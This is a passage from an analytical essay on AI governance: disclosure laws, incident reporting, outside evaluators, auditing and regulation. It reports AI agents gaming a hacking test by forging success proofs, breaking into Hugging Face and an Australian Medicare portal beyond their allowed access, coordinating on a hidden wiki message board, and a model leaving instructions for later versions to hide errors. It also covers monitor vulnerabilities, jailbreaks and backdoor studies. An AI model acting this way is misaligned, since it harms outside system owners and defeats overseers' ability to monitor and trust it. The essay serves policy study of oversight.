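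New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. CalMatters (2025) cited a report that legislators would rewrite it largely to match California's wording. The biggest difference is the reporting deadline, which in New York is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They must publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to manage serious risks. Under the code's transparency chapter, businesses that build products on a model can also get technical information from its developer, so a Polish software company could learn things about an American model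 that the company's customers could not.

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process in 2023, and its reporting framework is open to companies anywhere. A company answers a long questionnaire about how it manages risks, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

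| Scheme | What the public can read | What officials receive | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with some redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, with some redactions | Incident reports | 72 hours |
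| EU code | Summaries, if necessary to manage serious risks | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Hiroshima Process | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | Nothing further | None |

None of these schemes obliges an American developer to warn an Australian ministry that one of its models has broken into the ministry's computers.

### How much developers disclose

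Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored large AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether a company reveals what it pays the people who label its data. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 six months later. For the second round, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and much of the improvement came from facts the companies had never published. Companies evidently reveal more when someone asks them specific questions and publishes a ranking.

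The average score then fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The fall overstates how much companies' openness declined, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not scored before. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six themselves, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The index measures only how much a company reveals, so a developer could score well by describing poor safety practices in detail.

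Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. The companies earned about half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. These low scores are hard to interpret because a company with excellent security might sensibly keep the details secret.

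Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave the frameworks between 8 and 35 percent.

A company can also rewrite its framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, when a test was required or what the company had to do about the result. Zhu then checked whether the company had disclosed the change in its own account of the revision.

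The revisions for which companies had published an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them. For another 134, the accounts mentioned the general subject but left out what had changed or whether the commitment had become weaker. Together these make up 64 percent of the changes. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that accelerated research "substantially", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. It removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

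Across all the revisions Zhu studied, 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Companies failed to point out 70 percent of the weakenings to readers, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. This difference may not be deliberate, since the people who write an announcement may simply be proudest of what they have added.

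Zhu relied heavily on Claude models to classify the changes, and no other person coded them independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models' classifications differed most often on whether an account had described a change fully or only in part, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the finding that companies left out 30 percent of changes altogether. Readers can check the classifications, though, because Zhu published the documents and coding sheets.

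Anthropic was the only company to publish marked-up copies that showed every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take a developer very little work, since its lawyers presumably have such a list already.

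### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions completed before and after the law took effect and found that the share of changes companies failed to identify was 60 percent before and 67 percent after. Only eight revisions came with company accounts of what had changed, so the law may have made no difference or a small one in either direction. A justification can also be truthful and still leave out most of the changes.

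SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, which might encourage them to promise less, but there is no sign of this so far. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them was 78 percent before the law and 72 percent after. There were too few revisions for this comparison to prove much.

In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently over long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

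The episode shows how much publication can achieve without further powers. An outside group read the framework, compared it with what the company had done and publicly complained, as the law's supporters had hoped. But it could not make OpenAI produce the internal documents that might have settled what the disputed sentence meant. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

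*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The law covers stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without triggering the law's main reporting duty. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the stricter bill.

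The country's main AI disclosure law did not cover the attack, and people learned about it in other ways. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In early August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The officials were using the press to find out about the attack, and their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites reporting by Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

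According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California later that month to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill. The company may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have wanted a moderate amendment rather than a stricter one written by angry legislators. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for a further law, with safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

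### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health statistics service in June is a better test of incident reporting, because the victim did not know it had been attacked. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later gave to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

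| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
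| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement became public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. A much easier opportunity to raise the breach had come on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The two men did not discuss it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's journalism. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

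OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). A few days of this would be reasonable, but the portal remained vulnerable for all four weeks, and anyone else could have found the same way in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

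SB 53 allows 15 days for reports to California. If OpenAI had been required to warn the victim within 15 days of discovering the breach, and it discovered the breach on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With New York's 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard 26 days earlier than it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because both start only when the company knows that something has happened.

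A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched the records of billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. A company that kept fewer records would have had nothing to report. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring, perhaps by making developers keep logs of what their agents do on other people's computers and search them regularly. Such searches are expensive but possible. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on one, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

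The Australian government was slow as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office, and that Albanese admitted the investigation would have to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI's email had faults, but Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without it.

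By its own account, OpenAI has since changed its conduct, telling more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and promising to notify future victims immediately. Australia is considering compulsory reporting and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI changed after a company that had been attacked went public and a government then reacted angrily, not because a disclosure law required it. That government had a large enough market and press to embarrass OpenAI, and a smaller country might have received the same email without an apology.

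### When the company says nothing

OpenAI did not disclose another incident until outsiders found it. Its agents had been using a dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that the company had stayed silent about it for weeks.

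The researchers could do this because the agents had left traces on a public website. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own machines, nobody outside the company could have found out unless an employee spoke up.

Employees have a lot to lose by speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed these agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them and said it would not take back their shares. The disclosure changed the company's conduct within weeks because the terms were easy to understand and OpenAI needed to keep hiring people who now knew about them.

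SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue the company, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the law's other duties. Developers must also set up an internal channel for such reports. Protecting these employees could help with the law's greatest weakness, the difficulty of checking whether a company follows its published framework, because employees who work on safety know whether it does.

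But the protection is narrow. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who happened to find the Medicare breach might not qualify. It also applies only to reports made to a manager, another employee with authority to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority. Someone who had warned the Australian government directly in August would not have been covered, and a break-in that exposed statistics might not count as a catastrophic risk anyway. California's general employment law would offer some help to staff who report illegal conduct to American officials.

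Research on corporate fraud suggests that legal protection alone may not be enough to get employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of the cases revealed by someone other than management. The share was 41 percent in health care, where the federal government often pays whistleblowers part of the money it recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward. A reward might attract weak or malicious claims, and when a company has merely been careless, the state recovers no money to share. But employees who give up a fortune in shares to report a danger need more than the right to sue for their jobs back.

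### Whether seeing is controlling

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people expect too much of transparency. A reader can see a system's code or documents without understanding how the system behaves among the people who use it, and a reader who does understand it may still be unable to change anything. Companies can bury the important facts in detail, and governments can leave individuals to protect themselves with information they have neither the time nor the power to use. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine how a whole system of machines, companies and users works, and who can change it.

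Much evidence from AI supports this view. Zhu cites Ananny and Crawford because anyone can download a safety framework and still miss most of what changed in it. The Medicare breach is stronger evidence for the point about power. Once Australia had the facts, it could repair its own portal but could not inspect the agent or stop OpenAI from running another.

Defenders of disclosure can answer that information is useful even to people without power. If a bank in Nairobi learns that a model often misreads contracts in Kiswahili, it can have a person check them, even if no better model exists. Disclosure can also help control developers when someone else has the authority to act on it. A framework on a company's website only describes the company's intentions until a statute lets an attorney general sue over false claims about it.

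More worryingly, disclosure may replace stronger rules. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed SB 53 a year later, and a company that has published hundreds of pages about safety can more easily argue that it needs no further supervision. Ziosi and her co-authors instead see SB 53 as a first step that will give legislators the evidence to go further. California's November recommendations fit that hope but support it only weakly, because the incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 mostly became public independently of the law.

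Disclosure seems to work best when the facts are simple, when they come from someone other than the company, and when readers can take their business or labour elsewhere. All three conditions held for Los Angeles diners. A government that wants similar results from AI disclosure could ask every large developer the same few questions, such as how many times its agents entered other people's systems without permission and how long it took to tell the owners. Publishing the answers side by side would let a hospital compare developers without reading their frameworks. Someone outside the companies would still have to check the numbers, as the air monitors did for lead.

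## Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators can test a developer's claims, but what they can prove depends on what they can access. So far, developers have mostly decided how much access to give them.

### What each level of access can show

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help anyone break into a bank. Anyone with an account can test this by asking for that help in many ways. This is "black-box" access, in which the tester sees the model's answers but not how it produces them. The tester can refute the claim by getting one useful answer, but can't prove it however many times the model refuses. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, and real attackers would try similar things, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, which could still mean about a thousand successes in a million attempts.

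*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, partly because evaluators can easily repeat their queries and see how the actual system behaves. But a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter around it, and a user can't tell which. Someone who stole the model's weights wouldn't be restricted by the filter, so to find out what a thief could do, evaluators need early access to a version that has no filters and hasn't been trained to refuse.

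METR had access of this kind when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and let the testers read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Even so, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about black-box tests, where a model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because nobody asked it in the right way.

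With "white-box" access, evaluators can examine a model's internal calculations and retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training records and the company's own test results. Testing only a model's outputs can miss hidden behaviour. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, a tester who always gave the year as 2023 would have seen only secure code. Training records can also reveal behaviour that a finished model no longer shows. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling later versions to hide errors from users.

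Even an evaluator who knew everything about a model would not necessarily know how the company handles it. Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many of these dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its agents. And a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. An evaluator working inside the company can observe training and everyday use, read the monitoring system's code and question the staff.

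| Access | A claim it can check | A claim it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product refuses a particular request | The model lacks the dangerous skill |
| Early use without safeguards | The model fails a particular dangerous task | No hidden behaviour would appear under other conditions |
| Internals and training records | Retraining does not easily bring out a hidden skill | Staff follow the company's safety procedures |
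| A seat inside the firm | The monitoring system covers the agents it should | The company will behave the same way after the evaluators leave |

Public testing is still needed even with more access to AI systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

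### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

The main public evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't threaten their income, but both need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. The best-known private evaluators are small organisations, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, that it had given the two public institutes and several private evaluators early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release.

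An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

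Government testers have improved products without having the power to stop them. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it let the British institute see the rules its safety monitor applied and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says the testers found seven "universal" jailbreaks, techniques that worked across many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the product. This is good evidence that a test changed a company's conduct, though nobody has measured how much misuse the changes prevented. If OpenAI had ignored the findings, the institute could have complained but could not have delayed the launch.

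### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR examined OpenAI much more closely after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agreement of 29 July to answer seven questions about the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

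OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they took a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out how to forge the code that proved success, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have launched the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

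The investigation improved as OpenAI shared more. On the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that covered the great majority of agents on the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. METR had originally planned to spend only two days on site, and a report written then would have been based on a much narrower selection.

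The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI chose the dates, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR could not query the main model involved. The three people investigating had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. METR warned that these agents made mistakes and that it could not rule out deception. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

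OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but admitted it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Refusing payment had protected METR from one kind of pressure, but it still depended on OpenAI and other developers for future access.

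### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators inside Anthropic would have access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already tried a version of this that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, on OpenAI's devices and under escort. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of unmonitored actions.

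Someone who only asked a finished model questions would have had little chance of finding that flaw. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in which the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed.

The pledges soon led to arguments over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two of Reuters' anonymous sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to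 remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluator inside the company will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

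Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Faculty may do the work honestly, but Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty's report is critical.

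On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it linked to its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

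Apollo's terms give embedded evaluators far less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. But their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI decides which employees they may speak to. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

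In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge, since an ordinary employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company choosing which colleague. Still, OpenAI did not have to sign, and the new terms on disclosing limits are better than those of the summer pilot.

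### What pollution auditors did when factories stopped choosing them

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, though it comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired its auditor, and both sides knew that a lenient auditor would get more work. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, usually less than it would have cost to take all the measurements.

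*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. Under these rules, they drew each plant's auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

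Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the old system's incentives were the main cause of the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the drop at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly against plants far above the limit, so other plants had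 less to fear from an honest report.

The study tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from any one of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor the state had picked at random if nobody repeated the readings. The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a group that funds such evaluations.

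Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies keep choosing their own evaluators. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it and can switch to another agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. They also cite a comparison between an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. After the 2008 financial crisis, American legislators considered having a public board assign agencies to some securities, but they settled for a study, and issuers still choose which agencies rate them.

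AI developers are now much closer to bond issuers than to the plants under Gujarat's new rules. A government could follow Gujarat by charging developers a levy, choosing evaluators at random from those with the right skills, and paying them a fixed fee. It could also have a second team repeat some tests. With a dozen major releases a year, repeating a fifth of the evaluations would mean two or three repeats.

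Some AI findings are as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. For example, a second team can quickly check whether a particular prompt gets past a filter. A judgement that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control is more like a credit rating. It may take years to learn whether the judgement was right, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate. The regulator would also need powers to act when an audit finds a problem. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants had reason to fear how the regulator would respond to the findings.

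### Turning audits into a legal duty

Illinois's SB 315 makes outside audits compulsory for large AI developers. That removes one of METR's difficulties, since a developer that must be audited can't respond to a critical audit by giving up audits altogether. But the old Gujarat audits were compulsory too, and a plant that submitted none risked closure. If a developer can choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes, a legal requirement may just create a market for lenient auditors.

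Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to cooperate, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. It would be safer to withhold the protection until someone else had checked the certifier's work.

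AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let the public report their misconduct. This would help people find out who audits whom and make a scandal more damaging to an auditor. It would probably not be enough alone, since Gujarat recertified its auditors every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they still produced false readings.

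### Secrets, security, scarce experts and false reassurance

Developers reasonably worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, since a few details about how a company trains its models could be worth a lot of money. Reuters reports that proposed precautions include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But information that rivals would value can also be essential for judging a risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained the main model, and that context might have helped outsiders understand the agents' behaviour. An independent official who could read the full report and settle disputes over redactions would protect the secrets without giving the company the final say over what is withheld.

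Access also creates security risks, especially when evaluators use models without safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges that giving outsiders no access before release would minimise these risks. But evaluators can do a great deal of testing while the weights stay on the developer's machines. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's servers, and the devices in the summer pilot never left OpenAI's premises.

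The shortage of experts is harder to solve. The summer pilot had two researchers, and Apollo's has six. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect secrets but worsen the shortage. Large consulting firms could supply more staff, though many will have other business with the developers. A levy would give independent evaluators a steady income and let them train more people, but the training would take years. Until then, it would make sense to assign the few experts to work where mistakes would be most dangerous, such as testing a developer's strongest internal models, and leave routine tests to others.

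Tests may also reassure people too much. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June even though two governments had helped test them. A hospital that saw only a certificate might have dropped precautions it still needed.

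Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they checked. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that they try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer, such as a claim that its monitoring covers all internal agents. A report could then list each claim, the access the evaluator had and what the evaluator could not examine. Before using the model on medical records, a hospital could check whether anyone had tested it on them, even if the hospital's staff did not follow every technical detail.

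## Regulation that binds strong firms and limits the regulator

An audit can restrain a developer only if somebody has the power to act on its findings, and that will usually be a regulator. A regulator strong enough to overrule OpenAI or Google could also favour its friends, punish its critics or ruin a small company by mistake. Regulation therefore has to limit the regulator as well as the developers.

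### Power that its holder can use at will

The philosopher Philip Pettit explained in *Republicanism* (1997) why power can be oppressive even when its holder behaves well. One of his examples is a slave whose kind master may never beat or obstruct him. The slave still has to keep the master in a good mood, because the master could change his mind and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this domination because the master can interfere at will, even if he never does.

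Interference can also occur without domination. A court that fines a company under a published law interferes with the company but doesn't dominate it, because the judge can't fine whomever she likes. Pettit worries about domination by private parties, such as employers, as well as by the state. A law against cutting off customers without notice would reduce developers' domination of their customers, but officials who could enforce it as they pleased would dominate the developers.

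Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power hardly limits anyone if its holder will almost certainly never use it. But the people under such a power can rarely judge that likelihood, and they change their behaviour to be safe. In June 2026 much depended on which US cabinet member handled Amazon's complaint about Anthropic. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, handled it, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. An anonymous source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said that people saw him as "the more reasonable actor" compared with the defence secretary. Even when the official is reasonable, a company that has to hope for one is dominated in Pettit's sense.

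Five tests follow from this idea. A regulator needs published criteria, because otherwise it can decide afterwards what counts as a breach. It has to give reasons and allow an independent appeal so that people can contest its decisions. The burden has to suit the size of the firm and the danger of its models, because a cost that Google hardly notices can close a start-up and leave its customers more dependent on Google. And the rules need regular review, or officials will keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

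| Test | June 2026 access order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No public standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be | Published duties, though some terms, such as "systemic risk", are broad |
| Reasons | No detailed written support, according to Anthropic | A formal request for information must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Appeal | Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review | EU courts can cancel or change a fine |
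| Proportionate burden | Every customer lost both models | Heavier duties for the most capable models |
| Review | No end date | The Commission must re-examine the Act periodically |

The Act does much better, but appeals under it can be slow. Google challenged a 2017 EU competition fine over its shopping service and lost its final appeal in 2024.

Urgency may justify some of the order's faults, because an official who believes that a model could immediately help attackers can't wait for a hearing. In similar emergencies, American judges can issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, but these normally lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but it would have had to persuade a judge to extend the order by 26 June, the day the department began to ease it.

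### Starting with persuasion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should begin with advice and persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate. They drew the possible responses as a pyramid, with conversation at the base, where most cases end. Above it come warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator takes away the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

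Persuasion takes few resources, and it keeps the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway. It works on other companies because they know that harsher measures will follow if they don't comply. So the regulator needs a maximum penalty severe enough to hurt them, and companies must believe that the regulator would impose it.

A regulator with only a drastic penalty is weak, because nobody expects it to close a company over a late report. It also needs intermediate penalties, such as fines and partial restrictions. In June, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to fix a flaw and then, without trying either of these, imposed a measure that shut down two models worldwide. It later eased the measure, first readmitting some American customers and then dropping the licence requirement.

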